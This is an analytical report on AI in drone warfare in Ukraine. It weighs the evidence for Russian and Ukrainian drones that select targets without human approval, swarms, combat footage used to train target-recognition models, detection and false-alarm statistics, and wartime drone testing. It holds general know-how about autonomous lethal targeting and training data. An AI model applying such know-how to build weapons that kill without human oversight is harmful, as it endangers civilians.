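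That rate would come to between 900 and 1,500 drones a month, which is a lot for a trial but only 2 or 3 per cent of the more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones that Russia was making each month in 2025. This may explain why the Institute reported daily launches but still concluded that neither side used AI drones at scale.

Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U drone near Pokrovsk in October 2025, Frontliner reports. In April 2026, CSIS described the V2U as the core of Russia's work on combat autonomy, able to operate independently, select targets and coordinate with dozens of other drones. This description does not show how often Russia uses these capabilities.

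If Russia had kept launching V2Us at the May 2025 rate, it would have launched well over 10,000 by the summer of 2026. Yet Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the July 2026 attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. Russia may have cut back the launches, or the V2Us may mostly have attacked military vehicles, where any dead would be soldiers. Earlier drones may also have killed civilians without anyone establishing how they had chosen their targets.

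A drone's type does not reliably indicate how autonomous it is. Frontliner describes the Geran-4 as detecting and striking targets on its own. But in September 2026, Beskrestnov still expected AI target identification to come to the Geran family later. That month, a Geran-5 hit a business centre in Kyiv while another drone relayed its signals. Drones that look alike from the ground can run different software, and Russia can change the software between attacks.

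### Ukraine's tests

The clearest case of autonomy in use in Ukraine is a one-off test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports his account that ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator Mode", in which the software attacked whatever it found in a set area. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

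Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and the result was inferred from what the second group of drones saw. With ten drones and about three targets, the test does not show whether pilots would have done better, nor does it indicate regular use. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions (InternetUA, 2026, summarising an Ars Technica report).

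Ukraine has since returned to the idea. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects targets independently in occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August. Fedorov's statement is somewhat credible because it is hard to reconcile with the official position that people always decide, though he may also have wanted to advertise Ukraine's progress.

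### What the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia can prove

The best physical evidence for a drone that selects targets comes from the attack of 6 July 2026, which The New York Times reported on 24 August. The drone, a Molniya, was flying in a group of about six. Investigators believe operators chose a petrol station and left the software to pick a target there, such as a propane tank. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

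The investigators had several findings to work with, and each supports a different part of this account.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | Which functions the software performed |
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | No operator was steering | Whether the drone was searching or flying to a preset point |
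| Stored images of the terrain | Visual navigation | Any choice of target |
| Readable code listing kinds of object | Training to recognise and attack those objects | Whether it recognised one on this flight |
| The impact on an apartment building | The drone missed | What it was aiming at |

The recognition code is the most important finding, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates does not need to recognize a propane tank. Together with the missing antenna, the code is strong evidence that Russia built these drones to choose a target with nobody able to intervene.

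The evidence is weaker for the flight that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, each with an Nvidia module, but Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. Accounts also differ on where the readable data came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules both from the attack and from intact test drones. A log of what the software detected in the last seconds of the flight would largely settle the matter, but nobody has reported finding one.

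The deaths might not have depended on the software's choice of a propane tank as the target. A drone on a preset course to the petrol station could have hit the same building. If so, these people died because of poor navigation. The drone would be no less autonomous, but the case is a poor test of how well the software tells one object from another.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the evidence. Nvidia identified its Jetson Orin module from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The module can run navigation software as easily as target recognition. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same module in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. Its presence makes AI on the missile plausible but does not show what the AI would do.

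It is especially hard to tell from wreckage whether a person had to approve an attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software can search for a target and attack it without an operator. If so, removing the approval step requires no new parts, and drones with and without it could look the same when examined. The Molniya case is unusually clear because the antenna was missing.

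The drones that reach investigators are also a biased sample. Some of those used in the Zaporizhzhia attack survived largely intact because they failed to explode, whereas drones that explode as intended leave less to examine. Ukraine's drones mostly come down in territory that Russia controls, where independent investigators cannot study them. Outsiders know about Russian autonomy largely from parts and code, but about Ukrainian autonomy largely from interviews, which may explain part of the apparent difference between the two sides.

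### Swarms

A group of drones is a swarm in the useful sense only if the drones divide the work among themselves. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer makes this possible on a small scale by letting a group decide which drone strikes first and adjust if one fails. Ukrainian forces had flown more than 100 missions with it by mid-2025, but Euromaidan Press found that swarms were still not widely used. Swarms appeal to an army short of pilots, who struggle to control more than about five drones at once.

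Swarming and target selection are separate functions. A person can pick the target and leave the drones to arrange the order of attack, and a single drone can choose a target with no others nearby. The Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia seem to have selected targets without swarming. They transmitted no radio signals, so they could not have divided up targets by radio. The V2Us' coloured wings might allow some coordination by camera, but forming a shared plan requires much more than recognising a nearby drone.

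Ukraine has also tried a "mother drone", the GOGOL-M, which carries two FPV drones to targets up to 300 km away. Its makers announced the first autonomous missions in May 2025, and Fedorov said the system could find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the system's real autonomy and effectiveness were still unclear. Even if it works as described, it mainly extends the reach of small drones.

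### Did AI turn the fighting in 2026?

Ukraine's military position improved in 2026 as AI-guided drones were spreading, but the drones may not have been the main cause. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* said that Russian units were performing worse and that their constant pressure on Ukrainian positions had become intermittent. Better use of drones helped, the speaker said, but "much more of it is about a better integration of drones, infantry, artillery". Ukrainian casualties fell as a result, and brigades recovered their strength.

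Axe is more impressed by the technology and thinks AI-assisted mid-range drones may prove decisive. The two views are partly about different places, since the RUSI speaker describes the fighting around Ukrainian positions and Axe describes supply routes up to about 240 km behind the front. A Russian unit that loses its supply lorries will attack less often, which from a Ukrainian trench looks like worsening performance. The RUSI speaker could therefore be attributing some of the effect of mid-range strikes to worsening Russian performance.

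Even then, the number of drones might explain most of the increase in hits. Suppose an army goes from 1,000 mid-range drones a month with a 20 per cent hit rate to 4,000 with a 30 per cent hit rate. Its monthly hits rise from 200 to 1,200. At the old hit rate, 4,000 drones would still have made 800 hits, so at most 400 of the 1,000 extra hits depended on better guidance. Software would account for a larger share if the old guidance had been nearly useless under jamming, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate that share for Ukraine.

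RUSI's explanation is more convincing for the front line, where AI guidance was still on a minority of drones and had trouble with trees and moving vehicles. But RUSI gives no figures to support it, and it does not rule out a large effect on Russian supplies. Any such effect may not last. In December 2026 Kryzhanivska reported a Ukrainian officer's view that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kg, could no longer disrupt logistics on either side, and that FPVs and heavier mid-range drones had taken over most of their work.

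### Where each function stood in December 2026

The evidence is strongest for functions that leave targeting decisions to a person. In the table, "strong" means physical remains or footage match users' accounts, "moderate" means physical remains exist but there is little record of use, and "weak" means the evidence is mainly statements from people with an interest in the claim.

| Function | Ukraine | Russia | Strength of the evidence |
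|---|---|---|---|
| Following a stored route | Routine on long-range drones | Routine on Gerans | Strong |
| Visual navigation | In use on long-range drones | In use on the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya | Strong that both use it; no reliable count |
| Terminal guidance to a target that a person has marked | Tens of thousands of FPV modules, and probably thousands of Hornets | In use since 2023, on an unknown scale | Strong that both use it; weak on the share of strikes |
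| Target recognition | Built into the Hornet | Built into the V2U and some Molniyas | Moderate |
| Selecting a target without human approval | One test in 2024; trials in Crimea in 2026 | V2U trials from 2025; Molniya trials from May 2026 | Moderate for Russia, weak for Ukraine |
| Dividing an attack among several drones | More than 100 Swarmer missions by mid-2025 | Small groups of V2Us | Weak |

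## What does combat data add to AI models?

Software can recognise a target only if it has learned from suitable images. The public photographs used to train a vision model include plenty of lorries, but few that are half hidden under netting and appear as a small blur in a cheap thermal camera. Ukraine has millions of such images because drones film so much of the fighting. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) reports that foreign allies and companies have sought them to train their own models.

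A country at peace can't film an enemy army at war, so combat footage may be the hardest part of Ukraine's experience to reproduce elsewhere. But staged or computer-generated images might train AI models nearly as well.

### From drone video to a better model

Ukraine's best-known collection of combat data is Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models that run on drones and other unmanned systems. The team behind the army's DELTA software built it, and most of its images come from DELTA. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the collection holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and flying targets such as Shaheds.

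To annotate a frame, which is a single image from a video, a person marks each object and records what it is. If each frame takes 20 seconds, 5 million frames would take about 28,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working full time for a year. Many companies could afford that. The ministry says private firms would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of this size and quality. If the ministry is right, the main obstacle must be getting the footage.

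During training, the model predicts what each image contains and where. The training software compares the prediction with the annotation, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. Developers usually start with an existing model. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine took publicly available AI models and trained them on military data. In that case, new examples from the war were used to adapt existing models rather than invent new ones.

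Developers then test the model on footage it has not seen, and this is easy to get wrong. Two frames filmed a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by memorizing the scene. A sound test uses whole flights that were kept out of training, preferably from a later month and another part of the front.

Once the model is running on drones, new flights show where it fails. People annotate the failures and developers train it again. CSIS says Ukrainian firms prefer small models partly because they can retrain them quickly when conditions change. A firm can collect images on its own combat flights or from social media, and the military can select relevant parts of its much larger collection for the firm to train on. The military has to be selective because each product needs different images. A company building an interceptor,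 for example, needs thousands of images of Shaheds but none of tanks or trenches, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*.

Combat footage also records how people behave under attack. United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions soldiers who jump aside and drivers who swerve to avoid a drone. Volunteers on a test range know they won't be killed, so they are unlikely to move in quite the same way.

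### What does "70 per cent of all enemy targets" mean?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a system trained on the Avengers images processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA. The ministry says the system detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, by day and by night, but does not explain how it tested this.

Nobody knows how many targets were present, so the software's true detection rate is hard to measure. Measuring it against the targets that human analysts found in the same footage leaves out any that both the analysts and the software missed. If analysts find 80 of 100 vehicles, and the software detects 70 per cent of those 80 and none of the other 20, its measured detection rate is 70 per cent but its true rate is 56 per cent.

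The result also depends on what counts as a detection. A drone usually films a vehicle for many frames. Software that recognises the vehicle in only 30 per cent of frames has a 76 per cent chance of finding it at least once in four independent looks. So the ministry's figure could describe a strong detector, or a fairly weak one that gets several chances at each vehicle.

The ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate either. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that the software is useful, because software that marked every frame as containing a target would detect 100 per cent of targets.

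### Most frames are empty

Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 95 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty frames. If one frame in 500 contains a target, 200 of every 100,000 frames do, and the detector finds 190 of them. It also raises 998 false alarms on the other 99,800 frames, so only 190 of its 1,188 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct.

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
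|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of targets, false alarms on 1% of empty frames | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| Finds every target, same false-alarm rate | 200 | 998 | 17% |
| Finds 95% of targets, false alarms on 0.1% of empty frames | 190 | 100 | 66% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% makes a detector's alarms four times as reliable, while finding the last few targets barely changes the result. Once a detector is fairly good, another thousand pictures of tanks may therefore improve it less than a thousand pictures of things that only look like tanks.

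Combat drones constantly film scenes that can cause AI to misidentify targets. A Ukrainian commander complained, for example, that AI could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. Developers can correct this error by collecting images of puddles and labelling them as containing no target. Tests on a range would catch it only if somebody thought to include puddles. The same applies to fog, snow, burnt-out wrecks and especially decoys, because the enemy keeps designing new ones. Hours of footage in which nothing happens can therefore be as useful as the strikes shown in publicity videos.

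Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026) counts more than six million object detections in the Avengers collection, but neither that number nor the total of 5 million frames shows how many frames are empty. Too few empty frames would make test results misleading as well as harming training. If half of the frames in a test contained targets, 99 per cent of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be right, but five out of six of its alarms at the front would still be false.

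Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of footage. If a detector raises no false alarm on *n* independent empty frames, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 frames, and showing this separately for snow, fog, dusk and darkness takes about 3,000 for each. Frames from one flight are too alike to count as independent, so the footage has to come from many flights. An army that collects terabytes of video a day, the figure in the title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, gets this footage with almost no extra effort.

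Real systems usually wait until an object appears in several frames before raising an alarm. This removes momentary false detections, but a bush that looks like a tank in one frame will often look like one in the next.

The harm a false alarm does depends on who acts on it. In DELTA, a person can look at the image and dismiss it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes two common ways that drones use models trained on the Avengers data. One is terminal guidance, where a person has already distinguished the target from empty ground. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If it attacked on every alarm from the hypothetical detector, five of its six attacks would be mistakes. A detector must therefore raise far fewer false alarms when the drone chooses the target than when it helps a person choose, and footage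 of empty ground is especially valuable for training detectors for such drones.

### Who can train on the data?

In January 2026 Brave1 and the American software company Palantir launched the Dataroom, a secure environment in which firms train and test models on military data about Russian aerial threats. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that its first purpose was to improve interceptor drones, and that initially only Ukrainian companies could use it because the data was sensitive. By June more than 100 of them had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, and a low false-alarm rate depends on that variety.

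Avengers Labs is a separate platform with a wider range of targets. More than 30 Ukrainian defence companies were using it by September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Firms sign a licence with the Defence Ministry, which rejects any that are under sanctions or whose owners or managers have Russian ties.

Fedorov, then defence minister, announced on 12 March that allies could train drone software on Ukraine's data too. The ministry says it is working with more foreign companies because it wants AI and computer vision on every drone at the front as soon as possible. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that in April Ukraine promised German partners data from DELTA and other systems.

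Britain signed its agreement on 24 August. A month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs, especially in technology that works with poor communications or without satellite navigation (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). In November Denmark gained the right to train its own models on the platform and agreed to develop new ones with Ukraine, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026).

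Officials describe Britain as the first foreign partner, although the German agreement came earlier. Britain had also made an earlier deal covering data sets from the front, which the UK government announced in *Front line drone technology to fuel UK* when Keir Starmer was prime minister. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Britain was the first foreign country to get access to the machine-learning infrastructure itself.

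Another large collection belongs to Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the company would use 500,000 hours of video to train AI for drones. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO-allied countries can use the footage, according to United24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*.

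That is 57 years of video. At one frame a second, the 5 million Avengers frames would come to only about 1,400 hours. But the larger collection is not necessarily better, because a drone may circle over the same field for an hour. The number of hours also doesn't show how many different scenes the video contains or how carefully anyone has annotated them.

### Why must British firms train inside the platform?

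British firms have to bring their models to Ukraine's data, working inside a secure perimeter where they cannot download the underlying images, Livingstone reports. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to avoid endangering people who are still fighting. Ukraine had planned for this when it first invited allies in. In March, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI* described a platform on which partners could train models without direct access to sensitive databases.

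There are other good reasons to keep the images in one place. Ukraine could not recall a file once a partner had copied it. If Russia stole the collection, it could work out which vehicles and kinds of camouflage were least common in the training data for Ukraine's models. The data also gives Ukraine something to bargain with. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which is not legally binding, promises to respect each side's control over its own data. In return for access to its data, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, and British firms' proposals have to serve both countries.

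These terms have drawbacks for the British side. A firm that wants to combine Ukrainian footage with secret British images would have to put the British images on a platform run by another government. It cannot remove the Ukrainian footage from the platform to check the annotations or try a different method later, and Ukraine could withdraw its access. The delay of a few weeks matters less to a firm preparing for a possible future war, but it could hurt one whose product has to recognise this month's decoys.

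Britain's plans for the data were still fairly general in August, when a defence source told Janes that the country was considering using it for decision support and target identification. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the first pilot project close to deployment, which turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases and could later be used at airports and railways. The cables don't record images, so even a successful project would be weak evidence that the drone footage is valuable.

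Federated training goes further than Ukraine's arrangement because no single store holds all the data. Each army trains a copy of a shared model on its own footage and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a central computer, which averages them. If Ukraine trained on 4 million frames and Britain on 1 million, Ukraine's changes would normally count four times as much. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering learning from the battlefield in real time. That makes federated training appealing, but an outsider who intercepts the changes may be able to reconstruct something about the images behind them. If one army labels burnt-out tanks as targets and the other does not, the shared model will also learn an inconsistent mix of the two.

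### Where combat footage misleads

Jamming removes some of the most useful images, because developers may never see what a drone's camera saw once the drone loses its video link. Suppose that a model recognises 80 per cent of targets on flights that send back video and 50 per cent on the rest, perhaps because the targets best protected by jamming are also the best hidden. If half of all flights lose their video, the true rate is 65 per cent, but the developers measure 80 per cent. Training on the surviving video then improves the model on the targets it already recognised well.

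A surveillance drone overhead can fill part of the gap, but it films from higher up and at a different angle, so the vehicle looks different from how it appears on the camera of a small drone diving towards it. Drones that fly without a radio link return no images, so an army that relies more on them may learn less from each flight.

The annotations are also partly guesses, because nobody can inspect a vehicle behind enemy lines. If an annotator mistakes a good decoy for a tank, the model learns to classify such decoys as tanks, and its mistake is then scored as a success in testing. Footage of strike results can help, and Ukraine already collects a lot of it to confirm hits for its reward system, but it covers only the objects that somebody decided to attack. Even with correct annotations, a model may identify a tank's type but not which side it belongs to, because both armies use Soviet-designed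 tanks.

Recent combat data also helps correct for distribution shift, in which the conditions a model faces move away from those it was trained on. For example, a model might find 90 per cent of uncovered vehicles but only 40 per cent of those under a new kind of netting. As the share of vehicles with netting rose from one in five to four in five, the model's overall detection rate would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, even though the software had not changed. A test on last year's footage would still show 80 per cent. Adding millions of old frames to the training data would help little, but a few thousand recent ones might recover most of the loss, so live access to data from the front can be more useful than a large archive.

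The images also change from one country to another. Russian vehicles should look much the same wherever Britain or Denmark meets them, so training to recognize those vehicles should carry over well. But a model that has learned what empty ground looks like in eastern Ukraine may raise many more false alarms over northern forest or rocky coast. An army preparing to fight a different enemy would also need new images of the targets.

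### Could staged or artificial images do the same job?

| Source of images | Annotations | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | Often uncertain | Real deception, behaviour and clutter | Missing footage from failed flights |
| Test range | Certain, because staff placed the vehicles | Developers can repeat a scene under controlled conditions | Few places and few surprises |
| Computer graphics | Exact and automatic | Unlimited variety of weather, angle and light | Contains only what its makers thought to include |

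The three sources can make up for each other's weaknesses. If Russia introduces a new decoy, the first images of it must come from the front. A developer could then build a computer model of it and generate thousands of correctly annotated views in snow, in fog and at dusk. The British-Ukrainian declaration names synthetic data as a subject for joint research, which suggests that neither government thinks real footage is enough by itself.

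It is less clear how far artificial images could replace real ones from the war. An interviewer for International Policy Digest asked Samuel Bendett whether developers could expand about 200 years' worth of combat data into 2,000 by generating the rest, much as chess engines improve by building on their own results. Bendett did not rule it out but referred the question to AI specialists. The comparison with chess is weak because the rules of chess settle who won each game, while a battlefield simulator depends on its makers' assumptions about how soldiers hide and what a decoy looks like. A model trained on 2,000 years' worth of simulated combat may only become very good at applying those assumptions.

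To compare combat data fairly with other data, researchers would train separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of combat, range and artificial images, and perhaps on a mixture, then test every copy on the same later combat flights and count both detections and false alarms. Ukraine and Britain presented no such test when they announced their agreements. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that real data "significantly improves" the accuracy of target recognition but gives no figures. According to RBC-Ukraine, three products tested in Avengers Labs are already in combat use. This shows that the platform is useful in practice, but not that other images would have produced worse products.

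In a study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that AI could often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Breaking Defense reported this under a headline about classified battlefield data. The reduction is much the same gain as the rise in hit rates that CSIS credits to autonomous navigation, expressed in drones per target. It includes the benefit of flying through jamming, so it does not measure how much the training images contributed.

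Combat data probably helps with some tasks more than others. A Shahed has a known shape and often appears against open sky, which makes it fairly easy to reproduce in computer graphics. A gun under netting in a tree line is much harder to reproduce because its crew is trying to make it look like its surroundings. Combat images should therefore add more to finding hidden targets on the ground than to recognizing Shaheds, the task for which Ukraine first opened the Dataroom.

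## Does tolerance for failure speed learning?

Because an army at war will try unfinished drones, their faults may show up months before a peacetime test programme would have found them.

Combat also exposes faults that a small trial would probably miss. Suppose a software error crashes one flight in 50. A trial of 20 flights has a 67 per cent chance of missing the error, but 200 combat flights have only a 2 per cent chance. The developer still has to work out what caused the crash, which is hard when the wreck is behind enemy lines.

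### One drone, two approval systems

Helsing, a Munich start-up, unveiled its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024. The HX-2 weighs 12 kg, carries onboard AI and, according to the company, flies up to 100 km. Ukraine and Germany both ordered it, which allows a rare direct comparison between wartime and peacetime approval.

| Step | Ukraine | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Early orders | Helsing announced 6,000 drones in early 2025 | Trial contracts in April 2025 |
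| Qualification | Helsing expected it "within weeks" in July 2025 | Still incomplete in November 2026 |
| Use by troops | Combat missions since October 2025 | A brigade in Lithuania, from 2027 |

The Ukrainian dates come from the seller's side. The qualification date comes from a Helsing executive quoted in Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, and the start of combat missions comes from an industry source in Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026). For Germany, Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* gives the contract date, and Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) describes the later steps.

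Based on these dates, the HX-2 took about ten months from its unveiling to reach combat in Ukraine and will take more than two years to equip a German brigade. Testing accounts for only part of the difference. Germany's parliament did not approve the purchase until February 2026, ten months after the trial contracts.

The Helsing HX-2 drones that Ukraine tested also lacked some of their planned AI functions. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* describes an internal German military presentation, seen by Bloomberg, that listed terminal guidance, navigation and visual target acquisition as planned functions. Helsing rejected many of the presentation's findings, and Germany's defence ministry said its leadership had not approved the document, according to Kyiv Post.

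American procurement can be much slower. The 12-year average for a new weapon covers systems far more complicated than drones, but the Modern War Institute article also describes more than 3,500 pages of purchasing rules and an F-35 fighter upgrade that arrived two years late. According to the article, the US Army's test command has helped produce reliable weapons but is unlikely to keep pace with the changes in Ukraine or reproduce the heavy jamming there.

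The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a further step for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most of them before formal development and again before fielding, and changes to the system require new testing. If a developer issues an update every two weeks and each round of testing takes three months, soldiers will always be using software that is at least three months old.

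### How many flights does a comparison take?

Suppose an army wants to know whether new software has raised a drone's hit rate from 30 to 50 per cent. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. The number of flights needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

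The 0.4 is the average of the two hit rates, and the 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the hit rates, so smaller improvements take far more flights to detect.

| Old hit rate | New hit rate | Flights needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 40% | 50% | 388 |
| 45% | 50% | 1,565 |

If Ukraine really flew about 110 Hornets a day in the summer of 2026, those crews alone could have made the 186 flights needed to distinguish a 30 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one in under two days. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports that an exercise there that spring produced 17 HX-2 attacks in about three weeks. Reaching 186 flights would take 11 such exercises.

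Even the Hornet crews would need four weeks to tell 45 per cent from 50. By then the enemy may have changed its jamming, so the first and last flights would not be comparable. Crews on a busy front can therefore detect a large improvement very quickly, but they may never be able to tell clearly whether a small one is real.

Tolerance for failure depends as much on the price of the drone as on being at war. At $500 each, 186 FPV drones cost $93,000, which a peacetime army could afford. Germany's planned purchase of 4,350 HX-2s for €267.7 million works out at about €62,000 each, including simulators and other equipment. At that price, the same comparison with 186 drones would cost more than €11 million.

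### Why more flights may not settle the question

Combat units do not usually assign old and new software at random. Suppose that experienced crews hit 60 per cent of their targets and ordinary crews 30 per cent, and that a software update changes neither rate. If experienced crews fly 80 per cent of the missions with the new version and 20 per cent of those with the old, the new version will have a hit rate of 54 per cent and the old one 36 per cent. Thousands more flights with crews assigned the same way would make the army more confident that the update had helped, even though it had no effect.

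Developers can also wrongly reject a good update. If Russia switches on a new jammer in the week the update arrives, the hit rate may fall and the developer may withdraw the update. Changes in the weather or the choice of targets can cause either error.

Results from the same crew also tend to be similar, so ten flights by one crew provide less information than ten flights by different crews. If each crew flies ten missions, all with the same version, and the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.1, the army needs 1.9 times as many flights, or about 177 per version instead of 93.

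A fair test would not be hard to run. The army could load the new software on drones with even serial numbers and the old software on the rest, without telling anyone which is which. Each crew would then fly both versions. Since nobody knows beforehand which version is better, the test would not knowingly deprive anyone of a better weapon.

### Foreign drones that struggled in Ukraine

The American defence company Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the drones had trouble with Russian electronic warfare. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time.

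A new model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023, and Anduril says it proved that the company had dealt with the earlier problems. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault and said it had fixed it. The US Army reported strong performance in several climates but wanted better power management in extreme cold. These faults have little to do with jamming, which is consistent with a successful redesign. But Ukraine treats weapon performance as secret, so outsiders must rely mainly on Anduril's account of whether the redesign worked.

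Anduril's winged Altius drone has a less clear record. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, says it has destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". But in November 2025, more than two years after about 100 had gone to Ukraine, two crashed in US Air Force tests, one after falling 8,000 feet. Anduril called its failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and its chief executive told Semafor that "people get grumpy" when a company disrupts an industry.

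An aircraft had released the Altius drone that fell 8,000 feet. In combat, soldiers find only the faults that arise in the way they use a weapon, so if Ukrainian crews launch the Altius from the ground, years of combat would not have tested its release from the air.

The best data are for the HX-2. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drone reached its target in five of 14 evaluated missions in Ukraine. Helsing replied that the sample was too small for reliable conclusions. That objection is reasonable, since five out of 14 is consistent with a true success rate from about 13 to 65 per cent.

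The sample is still large enough to show that the chance of a hit differed between the front and the range. In the Lithuanian exercise, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets. If the chance had been the same in both places, a gap that wide would arise by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. But the drones may have improved between the Ukrainian missions and the exercise, so combat may not explain the whole gap.

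The tests may also have measured different things. Militarnyi's *WELT* cites a Bloomberg report that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one Ukrainian unit's trials launched, which three sources blamed on the catapult. Germany's live-fire trials in November 2026 concentrated on the last part of the flight, from approach to explosion. A drone that fails to launch half the time could get a perfect score in such a trial, although its success rate at the front could not exceed 50 per cent.

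Observers disagree about why the HX-2 missed. Politico attributes most of the failures to technical problems such as unstable video, whereas Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36 per cent to Russian jamming. Both could be partly right, because jamming can make video unstable. But a developer would make different changes to fix a camera than to counter jamming.

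A more detailed record might not help much. The German newspaper WELT, as quoted by IMI, an anti-militarist research institute, reported hits or near misses on about 40 per cent of one unit's missions with Helsing's drones. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed on launch or failed because of jamming or technical defects, and about 15 per cent were lost to enemy fire or faulty target tracking. About a quarter of the missions are unexplained, and both categories of loss mix enemy action with the company's faults.

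### Did the failures lead to better drones?

Several early failures led to improvements. Skydio's jammed X2 led to the more resistant X10D, and the Ghost led to the Ghost X. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian sergeant says that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first. The company responded to feedback, and the drone has since hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk. The sergeant's unit works closely with Helsing but had no obvious reason to invent the poor start.

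The HX-2 also seems to be improving, though the evidence is thinner. When DW's reporter visited, the motor failed on the first launch attempt, and cloud later forced the crew to abort. On its next deployment, the crew hit a truck. By October 2026, Rozouvan's industry source was describing growing demand and thousands of missions over the past year. That is hard to reconcile with Helsing's statement to DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, unless most of the missions came after that statement.

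A peacetime customer can also let a product fail and try again, a tolerance that people credit to war. The Virtus, a rival drone from the German company Stark, missed both its targets in a British exercise in Kenya in 2025 and failed twice in a German trial, according to The Jerusalem Post. A battery caught fire in both places. Testing exposed the faults, and the German army gave Stark another chance. By November 2026 the Virtus had passed Germany's live-fire tests.

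### Who bears the failures?

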